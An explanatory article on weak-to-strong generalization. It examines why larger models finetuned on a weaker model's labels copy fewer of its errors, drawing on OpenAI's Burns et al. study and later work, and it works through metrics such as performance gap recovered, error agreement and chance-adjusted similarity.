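# Why larger models trained on a weaker model's labels copy its errors less, and whether that would hold for superhuman models

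## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model learns a task from a less capable model's answers and ends up better at the task than its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term in work at OpenAI that trained large language models on the answers of small ones, including their mistakes. The large models usually outperformed their teachers. The larger they were, the less they agreed with their teachers' mistakes, even though they were trained to match the teachers' answers. Researchers have several explanations for this pattern, and these imply different outcomes when the teachers are people, which is the case that motivated the work.

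Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but is not specialised for any particular task. Finetuning then trains it further on a much smaller set of examples with answers attached. This adjusts the same internal numbers, or parameters, that pretraining set, so finetuning can draw on what the model has already learned.

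### Why a small model would teach a large one

People usually supply the answers used for finetuning. Companies turn base models into chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more common. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Burns and colleagues were worried about models more capable than any rater. A person could not reliably tell whether a million lines of intricate code did what the user wanted, or whether the code was safe to run. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, calls people in that position "weak supervisors".

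In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to experiment on, so the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one. They hoped the large model had already learned what it needed for the task during pretraining, so that the small model's labels would only have to bring out that knowledge, which is easier than supplying it. For example, a model that can write complicated code can presumably judge, to some extent, whether the code follows the instructions it was given. The substitution is imperfect, in particular because it may be much easier for a future model to imitate people than it was for these models to imitate small networks.

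### The procedure

The experiment needs a task for which the researchers know the right answers, and it has three steps.

1. Make the weak supervisor. The researchers split the examples in half and finetune a small base model on the correct answers to the first half. They then run it on the second half, and its predictions there are the weak labels.
2. Train the strong student. They finetune a larger base model on the weak labels. Nothing in the data marks which labels are wrong.
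3. Train the strong ceiling. They finetune the same large base model on correct labels, which gives an estimate of how well it can do the task when the teaching is sound.

Some weak labels are wrong because the supervisor wasn't trained on the answers to the second half. The errors depend on the example rather than occurring at random, since a small model fails on particular inputs for reasons related to its abilities. A student might therefore learn to predict the failures.

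Burns and colleagues ran this procedure on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, all converted into two-choice questions on which guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best next move. The third was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. The models came from the GPT-4 family and shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset. The computing power used to pretrain them spanned seven orders of magnitude, so the team could hold one supervisor fixed and vary the size of the student over a wide range.

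### Soft and hard labels

A weak label can be hard or soft. A hard label is a single answer, such as "yes" or a particular chess move. A soft label is the supervisor's full set of probabilities, such as 70% yes and 30% no, so it also shows how sure the supervisor was. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language and reward tasks and hard labels for chess.

In either case, training lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the student's probabilities fit the label. For a two-choice question, let *w* be the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes" and *p* the probability that the student gives. The loss is

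−[*w* log *p* + (1 − *w*) log(1 − *p*)]

and it is lowest when *p* equals *w*. Suppose the true answer is "no" and the supervisor mistakenly puts 70% on "yes". A student that also says 70% has a loss of about 0.61 (with natural logarithms). A student that knows better and puts only 10% on "yes" has a loss of about 1.64. On that example, then, training penalises the student for being right.

### Performance gap recovered

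The usual score for these experiments is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

If a supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that does worse gets a negative score, and one that does as well as if it had trained on correct labels scores 1.

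PGR depends on the ceiling as well as on the student's accuracy. If the ceiling in the example were 90%, a student with the same 72% accuracy would have a PGR of only 0.4. Larger models tend to have higher ceilings, so a larger student can be more accurate than a smaller one and still have a lower PGR.

Researchers still use both the measure and the setup. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to judge chat replies, using labels from a half-billion-parameter model. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents reached 0.97 on the same problem in five days. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production-scale model, it brought no statistically significant improvement, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment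 Researchers* (2026).

### Agreement and error agreement

PGR measures how far a student outperforms its supervisor. Two other metrics, agreement and error agreement, compare their answers item by item to show how much the student copies the supervisor. Agreement is the share of test items on which both give the same answer. Error agreement is the same share, calculated only on items the supervisor gets wrong.

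Here is one way the 60% supervisor and the 72% student could divide up 100 two-choice questions:

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Supervisor wrong | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The student and supervisor give the same answer on the 54 questions that both get right and the 22 that both get wrong, so agreement is 76%. The student repeats 22 of the supervisor's 40 errors, so error agreement is 55%. Another student could reach the same 72% accuracy by keeping all 60 of the supervisor's correct answers and correcting only 12 of its errors. Its PGR would still be 0.6, but its agreement would be 88% and its error agreement 70%.

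Overall agreement can reveal copied errors even without the full table. The supervisor in the example is right on 60 questions and the student matches it on 76, so at least 16 of the shared answers must be wrong. Burns and colleagues also found that their students' agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

Overall agreement is a crude measure of imitation, though, because two models that are often right will often agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors still agree on at least 81% of items. Measuring agreement only on the items the supervisor gets wrong excludes the cases where both models are right. The number of possible answers also matters, because a student can disagree with the supervisor on a chess puzzle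 by choosing a different wrong move, whereas a student that disagrees with a wrong answer to a two-choice question must be right.

### Why a larger student might be expected to copy better

Before seeing any results, most people would probably guess that larger students copy more of the weak model's errors. One reason is that the training loss is lowest when the student reproduces the weak labels exactly, including the wrong ones, and more powerful models generally fit their training data better.

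Larger models also have more capacity to memorize their supervisor's errors. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The chess students in the OpenAI experiments trained on 50,000 weak labels. At ten bits per label, enough to pick one move out of a thousand, the labels total 500,000 bits and would fit into roughly 140,000 parameters, which is very few for a language model. The estimate comes from models trained from scratch, so it applies only loosely to finetuning, but lack of capacity is very unlikely to have kept a large student from storing its supervisor's errors.

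Larger language models also memorise faster, according to *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022). They need to see each training example fewer times before they have memorised 90% of the training set. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the effect in very small networks learning random labels. The number of passes over the data rose exponentially with the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels would fill. On their fitted curve, labels that fill half the capacity take about 3,100 passes. In a network twice the size, the same labels fill a quarter of the capacity and take about 190.

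Memorising the training labels is not enough to produce error agreement, because researchers measure it on test items that the student has not trained on. To repeat the supervisor's mistakes on those items, the student has to learn the pattern in the mistakes. Larger models are usually quicker at learning patterns as well as at memorising, so we would still expect them to copy more of the supervisor's errors, but only if those errors have a pattern that the student can find.

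Earlier work on distillation also suggested that small size limits how closely one network can copy another. In distillation, a small model learns from a large model's soft labels, the reverse of the OpenAI setup. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) notes that the small model typically cannot match those labels exactly, and that it helps if its errors in matching them are in the direction of the correct answer. By that reasoning, a student with more capacity should match its teacher's labels more closely.

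Burns and colleagues reason that, with unlimited training data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should end up imitating the supervisor perfectly. Agreement would then be 100%, the student in the worked example would score the supervisor's 60%, and PGR would be 0/20, or zero. One would expect larger students to come closer to this limit. Real training stops well short of it, however. The OpenAI students had finite data and made one to five passes over it, depending on the task, so the limit is of little use for predicting what a given student will do after a given amount of training.

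### Inverse scaling

Performance on most tasks improves as models grow, but on some it gets worse, which is called inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to collect examples and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions. In one winning task, models must repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelt word. Small models usually do this correctly, while larger ones more often correct the spelling, apparently because they predict typical text more strongly.

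*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 prize tasks, performance declined as models grew but recovered once they were large enough. However, *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) still documents a minority of comparisons in which smaller models that handle both images and text beat larger ones.

Burns and colleagues borrowed the term "inverse scaling" to describe how larger students were worse at matching the weak labels where the supervisor was wrong. They were worse only at the imitation that the training rewards, and copying fewer mistakes is an improvement for anyone who wants correct answers.

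Wrong labels alone can produce inverse scaling of this sort. McKenzie and colleagues had contract workers check the contest's answers because a set of true-or-false questions with the labels swapped would almost certainly show inverse scaling. Better models would give more true answers and so score lower. The two-choice questions that a supervisor labels wrongly form such a set. However, the contest models had not been trained on swapped answers, whereas the OpenAI students were finetuned on labels that contained errors of this kind.

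## What was measured as the student grew

Burns and colleagues compared increasingly large students with the same supervisor to find out how copying changes with size. They measured size by the computing power used in pretraining, as a fraction of GPT-4's. A model with more pretraining compute usually has more parameters and has also seen more text, and the results do not separate the effects of the two.

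### Agreement with the supervisor

In all three settings (language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling), larger students agreed with a given supervisor less often than smaller ones did. On the language tasks, agreement fell most steeply on items the supervisor got wrong, and reward modelling showed a similar pattern. For chess, Burns and colleagues plotted only overall agreement, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from puzzles the supervisor got wrong.

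These results appear only as graphs, so the figures here are approximate. On the language tasks, a mid-sized student agreed with its supervisor on roughly 90% of the items the supervisor got right and roughly 70% of those it got wrong. At those rates, if the supervisor were right 60% of the time, the student would agree with it on 82% of all items and be right on 66%, six points more than the supervisor. Students in reward modelling seem to have copied even more errors. The scale of that graph starts at 70%, which suggests that even the largest students repeated at least 70% of their supervisors' errors.

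Agreement depends only on which answer each model prefers, so it can mislead when the supervisor is nearly undecided. Suppose the supervisor puts 52% on "yes" for some test question. A small student that puts 75% on "yes" agrees with it, while a larger student that puts 49% on "yes" disagrees, although 49% is much closer to 52%. The cross-entropy loss against the supervisor's label depends on the probabilities, and it is lower for the larger student (about 0.69) than for the small one (about 0.82). If cases like this were common, agreement could fall even as larger students fit the labels better.

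Burns and colleagues checked for this and found that the trend persisted when they used cross-entropy loss instead. Cross-entropy is imperfect too, because it also rises when a student becomes more confident than its supervisor without changing its answer. But the two measures can mislead in different ways, so the fact that both showed the same trend is reassuring.

The trend also appeared under different training conditions. The chess students learned from hard labels and went over their puzzles five times, while the reward students learned from soft labels and saw each comparison once. The trend is therefore unlikely to have come from the type of label or the number of passes.

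An effect of tuning is harder to rule out. For the language tasks, the team tuned the training options for their methods using only smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets. Options that suited a small student could have made a large one fit its labels less closely. But the large models learned well from correct labels, which would be odd if finetuning worked badly for them.

### Performance gap recovered in the same settings

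Performance gap recovered (PGR) rose clearly with student size only on the language tasks, although agreement between student and supervisor also fell on other tasks. This suggests that PGR depends on more than copying fewer errors.

| Setting | Passes over the weak labels | Agreement as the student grew | PGR as the student grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Up to 2 | Fell | Rose, often to above 50% for the largest students |
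| Chess puzzles | 5 | Fell | Fell for any given supervisor |
| Reward modelling | 1 | Fell | Stayed low, usually around 10% |

On the language tasks, the median PGR over the 22 datasets was above 20% even when a very weak supervisor taught a student with many orders of magnitude more compute. It increased with the size of both the supervisor and the student. Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names with numbers in their graphs for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell which subjects produced the best results.

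In chess, PGR could exceed 40% when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Accuracy with those supervisors hardly changed as the student grew, and the curves suggested that accuracy might even decline for the largest students.

Large chess students seem to have needed a teacher closer to their own level. When the team used bootstrapping, in which each model labels puzzles for the next larger one, accuracy kept rising with student size. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

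Reward-modelling students almost never recovered more than 20% of the gap, even when they were close to their supervisors in size. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points when an extra stage of finetuning trained the students to predict the text of the chat replies, without showing them which replies people had preferred. The improvement suggests that the students were held back by the base models' lack of preparation for this kind of text as well as by copied errors.

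Part of the difference between the settings comes from the rising ceiling, which can lower a larger student's PGR even when its accuracy improves. This happened in an image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues, where the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The weaker of two students reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. The stronger student reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was 42%.

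### Disagreeing without being right

A student can copy its supervisor less without giving better answers. In chess, for example, it can replace the supervisor's bad move with another bad one. The table below uses invented figures for 100 puzzles, of which the supervisor solves 20.

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right, student plays the same move | 16 | 15 |
| Supervisor right, student plays a wrong move | 4 | 5 |
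| Supervisor wrong, student plays the same wrong move | 44 | 30 |
| Supervisor wrong, student plays a different wrong move | 27 | 40 |
| Supervisor wrong, student plays the right move | 9 | 10 |

Both students solve 25 puzzles. The larger one plays its supervisor's move on 45 puzzles, compared with 60 for the smaller one, and its error agreement is 38% instead of 55%, but nearly all of the extra disagreements are different mistakes. If the ceiling is 45% for the smaller student and 65% for the larger one, PGR falls from 0.20 to 0.11. So agreement and PGR can both fall while accuracy stays the same, which is roughly what happened to the real chess students with the smallest supervisors.

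In some cases, a large model finetuned on a much weaker supervisor's chess moves solved fewer puzzles than the same model with no finetuning. OpenAI's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or above, who are strong amateurs, so the large models could already play reasonably well before finetuning. A large student may therefore lose more than a small one by copying its supervisor, even if it copies less, because it starts with more skill.

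On a two-choice question, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is always right, but it can also disagree with a right label. Suppose a supervisor judges 100 pairs of chat replies and gets 60 right. A smaller student keeps 55 of the right answers and repeats 34 of the 40 errors, for an accuracy of 61%. A larger student keeps 52 and repeats 30, for an accuracy of 62%. Error agreement is 85% for the smaller student and 75% for the larger one, but the larger student loses eight right answers while correcting ten errors, a net gain of only two. If the smaller student's ceiling is 70% and the larger student's is 80%, both have a PGR of 10%. These numbers are also invented, but they show how agreement could fall in reward modelling while PGR stayed near 10%.

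There is some evidence that a student gains more from training on weak labels when its errors differ from its supervisor's. Goel and colleagues measured how similar the two models' errors were before this training, using a score that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Across tasks, the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 once they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Because they measured similarity before training, neither correlation shows how much the student went on to copy the supervisor's errors.

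### Whether training stopped early

Stopping training early is an obvious way to keep a student from learning its supervisor's errors, so it matters whether Burns and colleagues at OpenAI did this, and their account is inconsistent. They call the agreement trend surprising partly because they did not use early stopping, but they write in their appendix that they stopped the language-task runs early, based on the student's accuracy against weak labels on held-out examples. They may have measured agreement on separate runs that went to the end, or the first statement may apply only to chess and reward modelling, where they used no early stopping.

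The discrepancy probably does not affect the main finding. The stopping rule picks the point in training where the student best matches its supervisor on examples it has not trained on. This favours imitation, so it should raise agreement for students of any size, and there is no obvious reason for it to lower agreement for the larger ones in particular. The trend also appeared in the two settings without early stopping.

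PGR is more sensitive to when training stops. On the language tasks, median PGR was about five percentage points higher with this stopping rule than at the end of training, so differences in PGR between papers may partly reflect when training stopped.

### Attempts to repeat the measurement

Very few researchers have measured how agreement changes with student size. As of December 2026, no one appears to have measured it across a wide range of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Almost all the evidence for the trend comes from one team and one family of models, most of which OpenAI has never released.

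The one paper that looks like a replication is hard to rely on. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2024), in *Explanation, Debate, Align*, report agreement for small and large students under four training methods:

| Method | Small students | Large students |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning on weak labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Added loss term that rewards the student's confidence in its own answers | 0.89 | 0.80 |
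| Extra finetuning on task-related text | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Agreement between student and supervisor falls as the student grows in every row, as it did in OpenAI's results. In the first row, which covers ordinary finetuning, it falls by only three points, and there is no separate figure for agreement on the supervisor's errors. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama nevertheless take that row as a sign that larger models tend to mimic their supervisor closely.

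There are stronger reasons not to count Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama's paper as independent confirmation of the OpenAI results. They write that they used GPT-4-family models spanning seven orders of magnitude of compute through OpenAI's public API and replaced each model's last layer, but the API does not give outside users that kind of access to a model's layers. Several of their main results also match those of the OpenAI paper, including a rise in median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the confidence term. They describe experiments in two settings but report results for a third, ChatGPT reward modelling, for which OpenAI used a proprietary dataset.

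Work with open-weight models has confirmed that students can outperform their supervisors, but it has mostly measured PGR or accuracy. EleutherAI, a research group that studies openly available models, finetuned Llama 3 8B on labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, though it varied widely across datasets. The group reported no agreement figures and used only one size of student. The student had about 256 times the supervisor's compute, by the group's rule of thumb that compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the OpenAI models covered a ten-million-fold range of compute.

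Goel and colleagues came closest to measuring error agreement in open-weight models. They paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, and looked at items that the supervisor got wrong but the strong ceiling got right. The students answered 71.9% of these items correctly on average, so on two-choice questions they repeated about 28% of these errors.

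That figure is probably lower than full error agreement would be, because it excludes items the ceiling also got wrong, and a student is more likely to get those wrong too. The students also trained with the confidence term, which discourages copying. The figure is an average over all 12 pairs, so it can't show a trend with student size, and the students were so close in size that a trend would have been hard to see anyway.

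Goel and colleagues also found that copying can be useful. On items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time. The students had apparently learned some things from their supervisors that the ceiling models had not learned from correct labels. A student that disagreed with its supervisor more might get some of these items wrong.

More recent work has not filled the gap. Wen and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training on chat preferences, mathematics and code, but they mainly used a single pair of models and scored methods by performance gap recovered (PGR).

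The missing measurement would take fairly little work, because anyone who has run the three-step procedure already has the supervisor's and the student's test answers and only needs to count the matches. Repeating this with several student sizes from one model family would show whether the trend exists outside OpenAI. Comparing each student with its own ceiling would also help show how much of the trend is due to rising accuracy.

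*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes tests in which a student larger than its teacher learned from the teacher's outputs on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The student outperformed its teacher only when the data was limited. With enough data, its loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. A larger network can therefore end up no better than a smaller teacher. However, models with the same average loss can make different mistakes, and the experiment did not compare the two models' answers item by item.

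## How much of the fall is just rising accuracy

On a two-choice question, a student that doesn't repeat its supervisor's wrong answer must give the right one. So if larger students repeat fewer of these errors, they are also more accurate on the questions the supervisor got wrong. But larger models also tend to be more accurate when they learn from correct labels. The fall in error agreement could therefore be largely a by-product of general ability, and models that never saw the weak labels might show much the same fall.

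### The arithmetic of two-choice tasks

Let W be the supervisor's accuracy. Let *a* be the student's agreement with the supervisor on items the supervisor gets right, and *b* its agreement on items the supervisor gets wrong, which is the error agreement. The student's overall agreement A and its accuracy S are then

A = aW + b(1 − W)

S = aW + (1 − b)(1 − W)

Both formulas start with aW because a student that matches a right answer is agreeing and being right at once. On the supervisor's errors it can only do one or the other. Adding the formulas and rearranging gives

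S = 2aW + (1 − W) − A

If W and *a* stay fixed, every point of accuracy a larger student gains lowers its agreement with the supervisor by one point. Error agreement is the student's error rate on the items the supervisor gets wrong.

The example in the table is based on rough figures for OpenAI's language tasks, with a supervisor that is right 60% of the time. In the table, *a* stays at 0.9 while *b* falls.

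| Error agreement (b) | Overall agreement (A) | Student accuracy (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.54 + 0.28 = 0.82 | 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74 | 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70 | 0.54 + 0.24 = 0.78 |

On two-choice tasks, a student's agreement with its supervisor (A) equals the student's accuracy (S) when the student repeats exactly half of the supervisor's errors. If *b* is the share of errors repeated and W is the supervisor's accuracy, then A − S = (2b − 1)(1 − W), so for any supervisor, agreement is below accuracy only when *b* is under one half. Burns and colleagues found a few settings in which an added loss term that rewards confidence pushed agreement below the student's accuracy. Where those settings were two-choice tasks, the students repeated fewer than half of their supervisors' errors.

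Error agreement also changes faster than accuracy. With *a* fixed, each extra point of student accuracy lowers *b* by 1/(1 − W) points, which is 2.5 points for a supervisor with 60% accuracy and 10 points for one with 90%. A steep drop in error agreement under an accurate supervisor may therefore reflect a small improvement in the student.

The identity does not hold for chess, which has more than two possible answers. With the smallest supervisors, agreement fell while accuracy hardly changed, so rising accuracy can't fully explain the fall there. It remains a plausible explanation for the language tasks, where accuracy did rise.

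### An argument over what counts as copying

Commenters on the web forum LessWrong argued about this under *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about whether training on human data and ratings can produce AI that behaves as people want. One commenter used the same rough figures to break down the student's errors. On 6% of all items, the student missed a right answer that the supervisor had given (10% of 60%), and on another 28% it gave the same wrong answer as the supervisor (70% of 40%). The commenter attributed all 28 points to learning the supervisor's errors, and concluded that this was already the main thing holding the student back. A commenter who appears to be the same person wrote elsewhere in the thread that not much care had gone into the analysis.

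The supervisor's mistakes mattered less as the student's compute grew, and one objection was that larger models therefore did not seem to be learning more of those mistakes.

Another reply was that the division itself is wrong, because blaming the labels for all 28 points assumes that the student would otherwise have answered every one of those items correctly. There is no reason to expect that. Some items are harder than others and language models have a lot in common, so two models will make some of the same mistakes even when both learn from correct labels. If student and supervisor have about the same compute, a student trained on correct labels is more or less a second supervisor, so hardly any of a weakly supervised student's errors can come from the weak supervision. On this reading, the falling curves are mainly a sign of students becoming more capable, and OpenAI's agreement graph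 can't show how much weak supervision holds a student back because it has no curve for the strong ceiling.

The point about the missing curve is correct, but it also counts against the argument from the trend. Because a high rate of shared errors can occur without copying, a fall in that rate doesn't prove that copying has declined.

### Excess error agreement

The argument needed a comparison with the strong ceiling. Excess error agreement is the student's error agreement with the supervisor minus the ceiling's. Any errors the ceiling shares with the supervisor must come from something other than the weak labels, such as hard questions or similar pretraining.

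Two invented cases show why the subtraction matters.

| | Smaller student | Larger student, case A | Larger student, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's error agreement | 85% | 70% | 70% |
| Ceiling's error agreement | 75% | 65% | 35% |
| Excess error agreement | 10 points | 5 points | 35 points |

In both cases, the students' error agreement falls from 85% to 70%, but the weak labels have less influence on the larger student in case A and much more in case B.

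Burns and colleagues also treated agreement above the supervisor's accuracy as a sign of copying, and this measure has the same problem. A ceiling model can show such agreement even though it was never trained on weak labels. Suppose a supervisor gets 60 of 100 two-choice questions right, and a ceiling model with 80% accuracy gets 56 of those 60 right and 24 of the other 40. The two models are both right on 56 questions and both wrong on 16, so they agree on 72, which is 12 more than the supervisor got right.

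OpenAI plotted the ceiling's accuracy but not its error agreement. The accuracy still gives an upper bound on its error agreement. A ceiling with accuracy C is wrong on a fraction 1 − C of all items, so even if the supervisor also got every one of those items wrong, the ceiling's error agreement could be no higher than (1 − C)/(1 − W).

The student in the forum argument shared 28 errors per 100 items with its supervisor. If its ceiling had 80% accuracy, the ceiling would make 20 errors per 100 items and could share at most 20 with the supervisor, so at least 8 of the student's 28 shared errors would be excess. If the ceiling's errors were also independent of the supervisor's, the ceiling would share only 8 with the supervisor, and the excess would be 20.

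Whether the weak labels caused most of this student's errors also depends on the ceiling, the accuracy the same model would reach if trained on correct labels. The student made 34 errors. With an 80% ceiling, it would have made 20 errors even with correct labels, so the weak labels account for the other 14, less than half of the total. With a 90% ceiling, they account for 24. They account for exactly half at a ceiling of 83%, and for more than half above that.

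### Whether the excess grows with size

Excess error agreement probably rose with student size on the language tasks, judging by the published accuracy results, though nobody appears to have plotted it.

For a student the same size as its supervisor, the ceiling is close to being a second copy of the supervisor. It shares most of the supervisor's errors, which leaves little room for an excess. A much larger model has a much higher ceiling, and the accuracy it loses by learning from weak labels is

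C − S = (1 − PGR) × (C − W)

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, ordinary finetuning recovered only about a quarter of the wide gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model (a median PGR of about 25%). If the supervisor's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling model's 90%, a student with that PGR would score 67.5%. If the student also kept 90% of the supervisor's right answers, it would repeat about 66% of the supervisor's errors. The ceiling model could share at most 25% of them, so the student's rate would be at least 41 points higher.

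The 90% ceiling is an assumption, and a median over 22 datasets may not describe any one of them, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures. A large student can repeat fewer errors than a small one and still fall much further short of the accuracy it would have reached with correct labels. Measured by that shortfall, the weak labels harm larger students more, even though those students end up more accurate.

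The way accuracy changes during training is further evidence that some of the copying is real. When reward-modelling students were much larger than their supervisors, their accuracy often rose at first and then dropped well before they had seen all the data once. The student and the test questions stay the same throughout a run, so shared difficulty can't explain the drop. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its most accurate point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with the end of training. Finding that point requires the correct answers, so this isn't a practical method, but the gain is a rough measure of the accuracy lost later in training.

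### Correcting for chance agreement

The similarity score that Goel and colleagues devised subtracts the agreement that two accurate models would reach by chance. They started from error consistency, which other researchers had introduced in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. The term c_exp is the share one would expect if their errors were independent, which for models with accuracies W and S is WS + (1 − W)(1 − S). A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap.

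On two-choice tasks, c_obs is the agreement. In the earlier example, the student with 66% accuracy and 82% agreement has a chance agreement of 53.2%, so its score is about 0.62. The student with 74% accuracy and 74% agreement scores about 0.42. Rising accuracy alone would not have produced that drop. To reach 74% accuracy with a score of 0.62, a student would have to match about 97% of the supervisor's right answers and 61% of its errors. By this measure, better accuracy accounts for the fall in error agreement from 70% to 61%, and less similar errors account for the rest of the fall, to 50%.

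Goel and colleagues changed error consistency in two ways to produce CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers. The outer formula stays the same, but the terms become

c_obs = the average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × the average of 1/(n − 1)

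Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option *o*, and the sum runs over all the options for a question. p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and *n* is the number of options. So c_obs is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The factor 1/(n − 1) is included because two models that are both wrong are less likely to pick the same answer when there are more wrong answers to choose from.

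Distinguishing between wrong answers matters for tasks like chess. In the invented example with 100 chess puzzles, both students solved 25, but the smaller one played its supervisor's move 60 times and the larger one 45 times. Their error consistency is similar, at 0.63 and 0.57. For tasks with open-ended answers, Goel and colleagues recommend a version of CAPA whose chance term is the product of the student's and supervisor's accuracies, which gives scores of 0.58 and 0.42.

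Neither score can replace the strong ceiling as a baseline, because both measure similarity relative to what independent errors would produce, and real models' errors are not independent. In the 100-question example, the ceiling agreed with its supervisor 72 times and has an error consistency of 0.36, even though it was not trained on any weak labels.

### An estimate from open-weight models

Goel and colleagues' experiments on 12 pairs of open-weight models include answers from both the student and the ceiling, so they allow a rough estimate of excess error agreement. Across 15 two-choice language tasks, the supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy. The students averaged 75.1% before training on the weak labels and 82.5% after, while the ceilings reached 86.3%. The supervisor, the ceiling or both were right on 89.2% of items.

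Those averages determine how the test items divide up. The last column gives the trained students' reported accuracy in each group.

| Supervisor | Ceiling | Share of test items | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| Right | Wrong | 2.9% | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.0% | 71.9% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.8% | 12.2% |

The supervisors were wrong on 20.8% of items, and the ceilings were also wrong on about half of those (10.8% of all items), so the ceilings' error agreement was about 52%. The students repeated 28.1% of the supervisor errors that the ceilings avoided and 87.8% of those that the ceilings shared, or about 59% overall. That is only about 7 percentage points above the ceilings' error agreement.

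This estimate is calculated from averages and could be off by several points. Multiplying the last two columns and adding the products gives a student accuracy of 83.9%, but the reported figure is 82.5%. If the 1.4-point difference came entirely from items the supervisors got wrong, the excess would be closer to 14 points.

Even so, the ceiling models also made most of the errors that these students shared with their supervisors. The confidence term and the modest size gap between student and supervisor should both have kept the excess small. The OpenAI accuracy figures suggest that a larger gap could give quite a different result.

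The baseline is slightly unusual because Goel and colleagues trained each ceiling on the same half of the data as the supervisor, with correct labels, so that neither had seen the student's training examples. Sharing training data with the supervisor could make the ceiling's errors a little more like the supervisor's, which would lower the estimated excess.

Random variation also complicates the 71.9% figure. When Goel and colleagues finetuned the same models on a different random half of the correctly labelled data, about one in ten predictions changed. A second ceiling would therefore miss some items the first got right, so not all of the 28.1% that students got wrong can count as copying. Excess error agreement is less affected because it compares overall rates rather than selecting items that one ceiling happened to get right.

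The students' answers on their training examples give clearer evidence of copying. Where the supervisor's label was wrong and the ceiling was right, the students repeated about 44% of the supervisor's errors on training examples, compared with 28% on unseen test items. The ceiling had not trained on either set, so the difference probably reflects the effect of seeing the wrong labels. It also shows that much of what the students absorbed did not carry over to new questions.

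Students that copied fewer errors also learned less from their supervisors' right answers. These are the averages for each student over its four supervisors:

| Student | Errors repeated where the ceiling was right | Right answers matched where the ceiling was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 47% |

The largest student copied the most, but these models come from different developers and are too close in size for this to be evidence against OpenAI's trend. The pattern seems more likely to reflect how readily each model follows its labels. Matching more of the correct labels could have raised accuracy, since a model that was right whenever either the supervisor or the ceiling model was right would have scored 89.2%, almost three points above the ceiling.

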